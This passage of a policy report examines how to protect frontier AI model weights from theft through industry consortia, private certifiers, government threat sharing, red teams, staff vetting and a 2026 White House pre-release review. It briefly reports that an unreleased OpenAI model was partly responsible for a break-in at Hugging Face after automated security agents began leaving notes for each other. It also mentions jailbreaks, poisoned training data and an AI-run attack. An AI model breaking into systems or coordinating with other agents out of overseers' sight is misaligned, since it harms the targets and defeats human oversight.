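Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to admit auditors and accept the committees' decisions. The plan has no rule about leaving, so a developer about to lose its certificate could resign and blame the standard. The membership contract could discourage this by requiring a year's notice and letting the consortium publish the last audit result of any company that quits.

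The certification committee is a bigger weakness. Developers' employees would see where their rivals are vulnerable and then vote on those rivals' certificates. They might be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment in return, or they might delay a competitor's certificate. It would be safer to leave these decisions to the consortium's own staff, who could also keep companies from seeing each other's audit reports.

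FASSO would also do better to certify companies than individual models. Many of the safeguards that protect a model, such as staff screening and network monitoring, apply across the whole company. A register of certified models could also omit a model that is still in training, even though thieves may want that one most.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the members that FASSO would need. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum is funded by members' fees and does not lobby. Each member has one seat on the board. Most of the board members listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs, and none is listed as a company's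 head of security.

An organisation of this size could not do FASSO's work without much more money. If a thorough audit with a red team cost $2 million, for example, auditing all six members once would cost $12 million, four times the Forum's 2025 revenue. The members could easily afford that, so the obstacle is whether they are willing to submit to audits.

The Forum's main practical achievement is an agreement to share information, which its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

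- vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, including who is trying to break into or manipulate models and what methods they use
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Information on threats is the most useful for protecting model weights, because when one company discovers an intruder's method and shares it, the others know what to look for.

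Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks, testing models and fixing their own weaknesses. These limits protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of violating antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Even so, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information antitrust and export control laws let them share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

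Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge how much the information-sharing agreement has helped. The agreement is also voluntary, so a member that lost its model weights to a spy could apparently choose not to report the theft.

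The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents, arguing that companies would share less if warning each other could oblige them to report to a regulator. That separation is reasonable for near misses and suspicious signs, but the theft of model weights is serious enough that the law should require a report in any case.

The Forum also publishes advice. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on outside assessments, managing cyber risks, securing AI agents, and "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers without permission. The list's only general paper on how developers secure their own systems dates from July 2024. The Forum contributes to formal standards as well. Meserole's testimony cites a draft standard for managing frontier AI risks at INCITS, an American standards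 body for information technology.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in 2024, is much broader. It is a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit that develops technical standards. In October 2025, OASIS Open listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the coalition's founding sponsors. Meta joined in February 2026, by which time the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026).

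The Coalition for Secure AI's *Join Us* lists annual fees of $70,000 for premier sponsors and $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies, depending on their size. OASIS Open has named at least 11 premier sponsors. If those 11 paid $70,000 each and 30 other companies paid $31,500 each, the coalition would collect about $1.7 million a year, so it is probably even smaller than the Forum.

Between September 2025 and May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI published guidance on responding to AI incidents, managing the identities and permissions of AI agents, and dividing security duties between companies that supply AI and companies that use it. It also published guidance on signing models cryptographically. Signing lets a customer check that nobody has altered the weights since the developer signed them, but it can't stop anyone from copying the model.

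Most of this helps businesses that use AI more than it helps developers protect their weights. But the Coalition for Secure AI, unlike the Forum, has a formal procedure for turning drafts into standards. Each sponsor on its governing board has one vote, and the board can send approved work to international standards bodies. The coalition is also working on a security checklist and scorecard, according to its GitHub page. Frontier developers belong to both organisations, so they could draft a standard for protecting weights through the coalition and pay for audits through the Forum, though they would still have to agree on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

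### Commitments that developers can change

For now, security commitments come mainly from each developer's own published policy, which the developer can rewrite at any time. Anthropic made an important change to its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy set safety and security measures for each level of model capability and included a commitment to pause. Under that policy, weak security could have been a reason to stop work on a more capable model.

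Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay a release if its models outpaced its protections. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In announcing the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and provides for regular risk reports and outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on its own judgement, though he preferred that it do so openly.

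The February change concerned what Anthropic would do if its protections fell behind. An earlier change more directly affected the protections it already had. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. A month earlier, OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

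Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, saying that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. The group campaigns for regulation and lists no cases, but the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with its claim.

Anthropic's explanation also supports forming a consortium. If competition makes a commitment too hard for one company to keep alone, several companies could make it together, and none would fall behind the others by keeping it. This works only if the main competitors join and can't easily leave.

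### Private certifiers with a government licence

Governments could also license private certifiers and oversee their work. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this for the very largest developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which several private bodies compete. Each would write its own safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. A government commission would license the bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

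In return, a certified developer would gain protection from tort suits, in which people seek compensation for harm that someone wrongfully caused them. The protection would cover harm from other people's misuse of the developer's models, but not recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since someone swindled over the phone cannot sue the phone company for it. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would otherwise set the first AI standards.

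Ball doesn't make clear whether the protection would cover misuse by a thief, since he writes in one place of "misuse by others" and in another of "user misuse". By his own reasoning, it shouldn't cover a thief who gets in through careless security. He accepts that an electricity company should pay if it neglects its power lines and they start a fire, and a developer that guards its weights poorly is in much the same position. Protecting such a developer would give it even less reason to spend money on security.

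The value of the protection depends on how much a developer fears being sued. If it sees a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $10 billion case over a customer's misuse, the protection would be worth about $100 million a year. That would easily justify audits and moderate improvements, but not the $285 million of extra security in the earlier hypothetical example if that were an annual expense.

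Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would make participation mandatory. Its August 2026 plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal standards would set a minimum for every developer's safety framework. The regulator could raise protections over time but never lower them, so developers couldn't quietly weaken their safeguards, as they can now.

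At first, federal examiners would do all the checking. Once the government certified that there were enough accredited verifiers for a particular risk, each developer would choose one to work alongside the federal examiners. In the final phase, two private verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Federal staff would still carry out some of the examinations and would always decide whether a developer's framework was good enough. Passing would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

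Neither proposal would do much to protect model weights without changes. ARI's frameworks must address five risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but not model theft. Ball's list of possible safeguards also omits it, although he calls the list incomplete. Either plan could add weight security as a separate subject for examination. ARI's plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is how the chemical security programme ended.

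### One developer under each system

Suppose one engineer at a developer can copy its complete model weights without anyone else's approval. Under FASSO, an accredited auditor might find this serious flaw, and the certification committee would set a deadline for fixing it. If the developer missed the deadline, it would lose its certificate and suffer some bad publicity, but it could carry on training and selling models.

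Under Ball's system, the developer would choose its certifier and could compare several on cost and strictness. If the certifier found the flaw and the developer refused to fix it, the developer could lose its protection from lawsuits. But the developer might instead move to a more lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a lax certifier's licence. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection at once, so careful developers would avoid it. He admits this is a blunt instrument. Revocation also works poorly against theft, because a spy may use a stolen model for years before anyone traces the harm to a bad audit.

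Under ARI's plan, a federal examiner would look for the flaw first, and the government could penalise the developer for not fixing it. In the final phase, the developer's chosen verifier might miss or ignore the flaw. If the assigned verifier reported it, the disagreement would prompt a review, and the first verifier could lose its accreditation.

| | FASSO | Ball | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Developers and outside experts | Competing private bodies | Federal regulator |
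| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody | Developers above both thresholds |
| Who chooses the auditor | Not specified | Developer | Federal examiners at first; finally, the developer picks one verifier and the government the other |
| Who pays | Not specified | Not specified, presumably the developer | Government at first; later, developers pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator |
| Benefit of passing | Public certificate | Protection from some lawsuits | No penalty |

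ARI has the best safeguards for auditors' independence. A verifier paid through a fund still wants the developer to choose it again, but leniency is riskier because the government chooses a second verifier. ARI would also rotate verifiers and restrict staff moves between them and the companies they examine. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry, which would address personal conflicts of interest but not a certifier's wish to keep its clients.

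The small number of developers makes the problem harder. If ten developers split evenly among five certifiers, each certifier would lose half its income when one client left. ARI would cap the share of revenue that a verifier may earn from any one developer. With a cap of 20 percent and equal fees, a verifier that did no other work would need at least five clients. If ten developers each hired two verifiers for each risk, there would be 20 contracts per risk, enough for only four verifiers. The regulator might have to accept a higher cap or let verifiers earn money from other work.

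A second verifier also helps less if it uses the same methods as the first, because both may miss the same flaws. For example, none of the six services that scanned the mock online shop found its most dangerous login flaws. If a developer's chosen verifier mostly reviews documents, an AI regulator could reduce this risk by assigning a second team that specialises in break-ins.

### Lenient standards and expert authors

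Mitch and colleagues expect FASSO's standards to be relatively lenient, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. But they also argue that difficult measures don't always improve security, and that developers may know which ones achieve the most for their cost. Members may also take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

The consortium could avoid some of this conflict by offering certificates at several levels. If the register showed that one member had reached SL2 and another SL4, the consortium could admit both without hiding the difference, and customers and insurers could favor the more secure one. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) recommend in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that large buyers, investors and insurers include safety criteria in their decisions. They base this on interviews, published research and five tabletop exercises,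 which can suggest what is feasible but can't show that companies would pay more for a secure supplier.

Industry bodies can also revise their guidance quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI published six major documents in nine months, while the electricity industry and its federal regulator took more than six years to fix some gaps in their security rules. The comparison overstates the coalition's advantage, because its guidance is not binding. Speed can also weaken a standard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions issued between February and July 2026. Such frequent revisions can keep a policy current, but they also make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its promises. A consortium could allow quick changes to technical methods while requiring a large majority vote for any change that lowers the level of protection.

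### Antitrust law

Competitors that set common rules risk an antitrust case, especially if the rules shut out a smaller rival. Ball sees this as a reason to have a government or private body handle the information that developers share. A 2004 federal law gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against any harm to competition, and a body that has notified the antitrust authorities pays only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if it loses. The law doesn't give member companies the same protection.

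Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to reviving Anthropic's old commitment across the industry than to certifying weight security. Companies that agree on how to store weights can still compete on models and prices, so their agreement should be fairly easy to defend. Agreeing to pause training together would be much riskier, because it would directly limit what they produce.

### Developers that stay out

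A consortium can't protect the models of companies that don't join. xAI, for example, is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum requires members to have a track record of safety (*Membership*), which may keep out the companies that most need its help. It plans to try sharing information with non-member frontier developers, which would help them without relaxing its requirements for joining.

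Chinese developers have little reason to let American auditors into their networks. An American law couldn't easily force them to either, so their absence is a weakness of all these systems.

Open-weight developers might still want a certificate that covers tampering or the months before release. Ball's plan would give them a strong reason to join, because he thinks courts would otherwise hold them liable almost automatically when someone misused their models. He would let them have their own certifier and standards.

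Developers also disagree about how to treat open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, and that Google and OpenAI added their names within days. Anthropic had not signed. Nvidia then launched its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A consortium could avoid this dispute by applying its rules only to weights that a developer chooses to keep private, as the FRONTIER Act does.

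## Government help with threat intelligence, testing and staff vetting

Under the fourth approach, voluntary cooperation, the government would use its technical expertise and intelligence powers to help AI developers that want help. Developers can pay for audits and write standards together, but they need the government to intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or search the government's own files on that agency's agents.

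### Standards for protecting weights

To find out where developers lack guidance, Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 and looked for them in five documents. These were NIST's general catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53), an international standard, the payment card standard, and guidance from CISA and the NSA. Several measures had no detailed standard, often because the technique is new. The most important gaps included:

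- confidential computing, which isolates the weights inside a chip while the model runs
- limits on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights
- decoy systems that catch intruders, and monitoring tools that most employees can't access
- regular attempts, by software and by human testers, to break in and copy the weights
- vetting of investors and other people with influence over the company

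Whether a limit on outgoing data works depends on how it is set. At 1 megabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes 23 days, but at 100 megabytes per second it takes less than six hours. The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. Somebody has to try different limits on working systems before NIST can write a sensible standard, so the RAND researchers recommend pilot projects. In *After Mythos*, the think tank IAPS similarly proposes a small trial that would run a model under advanced protections to see whether they are feasible and what they cost.

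NIST has moved slowly. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of "overlays", which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to different uses of AI. The series will cover model weights and include an overlay for developers, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. In January 2026 it released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast rather than write text (NIST, 2026). That outline was still the newest draft on 20 October, when NIST renamed the project because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

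For developers, NIST plans to link SP 800-53 to its advice on building generative AI securely and to CAISI's draft guidance on preventing misuse. That would make existing advice easier to use, but it wouldn't fill the gaps by itself, because SP 800-53 is one of the documents with those gaps. NIST has also drafted a broader cybersecurity profile for AI and asked for advice on securing AI agents, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes. Both efforts will probably help companies that deploy AI more than developers protecting their weights.

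NIST could publish rough drafts sooner, and it has a pilot project for doing so. But an early draft could lead people to settle on a method before anyone knows whether it works.

Government agencies can also share what they have learned from running secure facilities, even when they can't share their intelligence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point but warns that protecting even some models from state attackers could take years. Many untrusted users access these models every day, so the developer can't lock the weights in an isolated room.

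### How a phishing warning would travel

Mitch and colleagues illustrate intelligence sharing with a phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive messages to AI companies' employees. An intelligence agency learns of the campaign and writes a "tearline", a summary that leaves out its secret sources. It sends the tearline to a lead federal agency, which passes it to the developers' security teams. They search their systems for signs of the attack, such as a web address the attackers use, and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agency. Developers that found signs of the attack then get more details.

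A company's report that it found nothing is useful because it suggests that the attackers skipped that company or that the warning was wrong. Removing company names from reports may do little to hide who sent them, though, because there are so few frontier developers.

Developers can also provide threat intelligence to the government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an attack that AI carried out with humans only supervising. Anthropic discovered it through its own monitoring, not through a government warning.

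The RAND study divides threat information by how far ahead it looks.

| Type | Example | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | An assessment of which states want to steal frontier models | Executives deciding how much to spend on security |
| Operational | The methods a state-backed group is using in its current campaign | Managers planning defences |
| Tactical | Internet addresses and malicious software from an attack under way | Security staff, immediately |

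One industry interviewee said that the government shares too much tactical information, which companies can often get themselves, and too little that would help executives make decisions. A good strategic briefing could change how much a company spends on security. In the earlier invented example, a company that put the chance of theft at 20 percent had reason to spend $22 million on extra security. If a briefing convinced it that the chance was 40 percent, it would have reason to spend about $35 million. Even if it became certain of a theft, it would have reason to spend only about $61 million.

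Employees with security clearances could read the full intelligence instead of a tearline, which has less detail. But they would have to read it in a specially secured room, and they couldn't repeat it to uncleared colleagues who run the company's defences. A tearline can be shared with everyone who needs to act on it.

### Why sharing often disappoints

Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies must deal with a confusing number of agencies. More information can make things worse if a security team can't keep up. The researchers also cite a 2019 survey of IT staff whose organisations used threat intelligence. Only 17 percent named industry sharing centres as their main source, and at most 18 percent named a government programme. The survey is old, and a company can benefit from a source that isn't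 its main one, but the figures are a reason to ask developers what they want before building another platform.

The study recommends a single lead agency for AI developers and considers CAISI, CISA and the NSA. CISA had a head start, having published a playbook for voluntary sharing of AI security information in January 2025 (CISA, 2025), but it has since lost influence. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force in November 2026.

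In July 2026 the White House announced another channel, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

The NSA now looks like the best lead agency for protecting model weights. It collects much of the relevant intelligence, and its AI Security Center already shares threat information with defence contractors. IAPS wants the NSA to offer frontier developers and their data centres a similar partnership. Some developers may not want a spy agency close to their networks, so the NSA would have to agree with each one on what data it could see and keep.

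### A legal shield that keeps expiring

A company that reports an attack may worry about lawsuits or the details becoming public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces those risks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law lets companies share threat information with the government and each other. The law limits companies' liability for sharing, exempts what they send from freedom of information requests and preserves their legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. It also offers antitrust protection.

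The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

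The February extension applied retroactively from September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. But a company deciding in October whether to report an intrusion could not have known that Congress would do this.

The White House wants to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for ten years. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend its protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who also blocked the chemical security programme, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

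Mitch and colleagues also wanted Congress to state that the law covers weaknesses specific to AI. The February extension changed only the expiry date, so a developer's lawyers may still be unsure whether the law protects a report about, say, poisoned training data. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence or two to the definitions.

### The planned AI sharing centre

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects members' reports of attacks and warns other members. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director were to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

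In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that talks with industry about a planned AI information-sharing centre were continuing and that he didn't know when they would finish (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). By early December there was still no public sign that the centre had opened.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres instead of creating a new one. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that outcome, but Mitch and colleagues also suggest a special group for frontier developers inside it. Such a group could start sooner than a new organisation and would be easy to close if developers preferred to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum.

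### Government red teams

Leading developers already have their own red teams or hire commercial ones, so a government team has to offer something different. Mitch and colleagues point out that some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian state hackers, and have experience testing isolated networks that hold secrets, without damaging those networks.

Government teams also sometimes test for longer than commercial ones. CISA's red team spent eight months assessing one civilian federal agency, including nearly 200 days of testing its defences. The websites of several commercial providers suggested that their tests usually last two to three months. More time lets testers imitate a spy who can wait for an employee to make a mistake. But this compares one long government exercise with typical commercial ones, and a rich developer could pay a commercial team to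 stay for eight months, although it couldn't buy the classified intelligence.

The tests are free for defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. A report in August 2026 called on the government to add AI to its list of critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as the lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), this would give AI companies access to a range of federal services.

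CISA may not have enough testers to cover every developer. The government cut the agency's red team staff in early 2025 as part of its efficiency reviews. One tester told the press that about 100 people lost work when the government cancelled a contract. Military red teams are also short of staff. Giving six developers an eight-month test every year would take four full-time teams.

Developers may also be reluctant to let these teams in. They worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' data, about disruption, and about giving officials evidence for tougher rules. The events of 2026 probably made them more reluctant. Anthropic might hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to a government that has called it a supply-chain risk and forced two of its models offline.

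The RAND study suggests starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders and show them each step. This builds trust and trains staff well, but it is a poor test of whether they would notice a real intruder because, like guards in the nuclear industry's mock attacks, they know when the attack is coming.

### Checking staff

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to vet developers' staff.

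| Option | What the government would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | Investigate the employee's background, then keep monitoring criminal, financial and terrorism records | Open only to US citizens |
| Tailored check | Look for particular risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, and tell the developer what it finds | Needs new legal powers and procedures |
| Pass-fail screening | Compare names with security databases and report only a pass or fail for each type of risk | A wrong result is hard to challenge |

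Requiring full clearances would harm research the most, because AI companies depend heavily on foreign-born scientists, and those who aren't citizens couldn't qualify. The agency that handles clearances also has a substantial backlog, although the backlog had shrunk by 24 percent by May 2025. Tailored checks might be open to foreign nationals, and the developer would decide what to do with the results.

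Pass-fail screening is the simplest option and resembles the checks that port workers undergo, but it could flag many innocent people. Suppose a developer submits 5,000 names, including five spies. If the screening catches two of the spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, the developer gets 52 names, 50 of them innocent. Without the evidence, the developer can't tell who the spies are and may dismiss all 52 people to be safe. Employees would need a right to see and correct the information, though the government would often refuse to reveal it.

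All three options also miss people with clean records, including a careless engineer or one who starts selling secrets because of debts. Full clearances offer some protection against the indebted engineer, since the monitoring covers financial records. Developers therefore still need technical controls, which can also reduce the number of people who need vetting. If only 100 employees have access to the weights, the developer can submit 100 names instead of 5,000, which also limits the harm to privacy and recruitment.

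The government may be unwilling to offer AI developers even a watchlist check, the simplest kind, since the Department of Homeland Security has refused to bring these checks back for chemical companies. Congress would probably need to authorise a broader search.

### Developers that don't ask

Government help can give a company reason to spend on security when it had none before. In the earlier example, the company had no reason to spend anything extra against an intelligence agency because each dollar achieved so little. If government intelligence and testing doubled what each dollar achieved, the company would have reason to spend about $21 million, which would cut the chance of theft from 20 to 14 percent. The best amount for society would be about $657 million, but briefings and free tests would not give the company reason to spend that much.

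Developers also don't have to accept the government's help. A developer could accept secret briefings but refuse red-team testing, or allow the testing and ignore the report. Careful companies are the most likely to ask for help, but a thief can target a company that didn't ask.

The government could attach a condition to its most valuable services. For example, it could send a red team only to developers that agreed in advance to fix critical faults within 30 days, the deadline suggested for SAFE-AI. However, a developer that expected a bad result could still decline the test.

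## The White House's voluntary review of frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump invited AI developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. No company has to accept. The review is the fullest American trial of voluntary cooperation so far, but it deals mainly with what a model could do to other people's computers, with only slight attention to how well developers protect their models.

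### Testing agreements with CAISI

The review builds on agreements developers had already made with CAISI. In 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

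By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that the testers could look for national security risks. Such tests help in judging how closely a developer should guard its weights, because a thief could also remove a model's safeguards. They don't show whether a thief could get the weights.

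The government soon made less of this work public. Within about a week, the web page announcing the May agreements had disappeared, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why (ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). A source told Axios that CAISI staff had been ordered to take it down and given no reason (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)). Officials later told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

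### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An earlier draft of the order would have set up a 90-day testing process. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, saying he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. He signed Executive Order 14409, with its 30-day maximum, on 2 June.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. Because the threshold concerns hacking,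 a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

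The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many news reports place them before public release. The order sets no limit on how long only the partners can have access, so the public could wait more than a month.

The order requires "appropriate" terms for cybersecurity, insider risk, confidentiality and intellectual property while the government has access to the models. This is a sensible precaution, since the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. But the order sets no security level for the developer's own network.

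The memorandum NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days later, comes closer to addressing that problem. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The agencies could connect the two documents by offering a developer a government red team as soon as the NSA finds that the developer's model is covered. This would concentrate the government's few skilled testers on the models that could do the most damage if stolen.

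The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not set a pass mark or specify what happens if the agencies find a model too dangerous to release.

### GPT-5.6

The administration intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. On 12 June it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to one source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

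OpenAI confirmed the request when it launched the limited version on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", teiss reported. The company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default (The Journal). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the limited version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google also gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber in July.

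### A finished framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Most public information beyond the executive order comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, chiefly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

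| Subject | In the executive order | In anonymous accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without a clear definition of either |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with a version as close to launch as possible |
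| Protection during the review | "Appropriate" cybersecurity and insider-risk terms | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Officials involved | NSA director decides which models are covered | Reviewers from several parts of the administration |

These accounts agree on the main points but differ on how much the developers knew beforehand. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

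It is also unclear what the companies have accepted. According to Nolan, those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini described the text as a draft and wasn't sure it was final. In either case, agreeing to a voluntary process doesn't commit a company to submitting any particular model.

Of the reported details, the limits on employees' access are the most relevant to theft. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's staff would have less access to the model while the government reviewed it, which would reduce the risk from insiders for up to 30 days. But like the pre-release checks proposed in Congress, the limits would come too late for problems that arise while a company is using a model internally. An unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced that incident to early May, when automated agents working on security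 tasks began leaving notes for each other.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its hacking ability. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests and first gave access to a limited group of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company based the delay on its own assessment. Without published results from the government's review, outsiders can't tell whether the review added anything to OpenAI's own tests.

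The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Is it a licensing system?

Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the government now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may use them. No single step creates a licence, he writes, but the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

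Some critics on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval system and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to gain approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it a de facto licensing regime.

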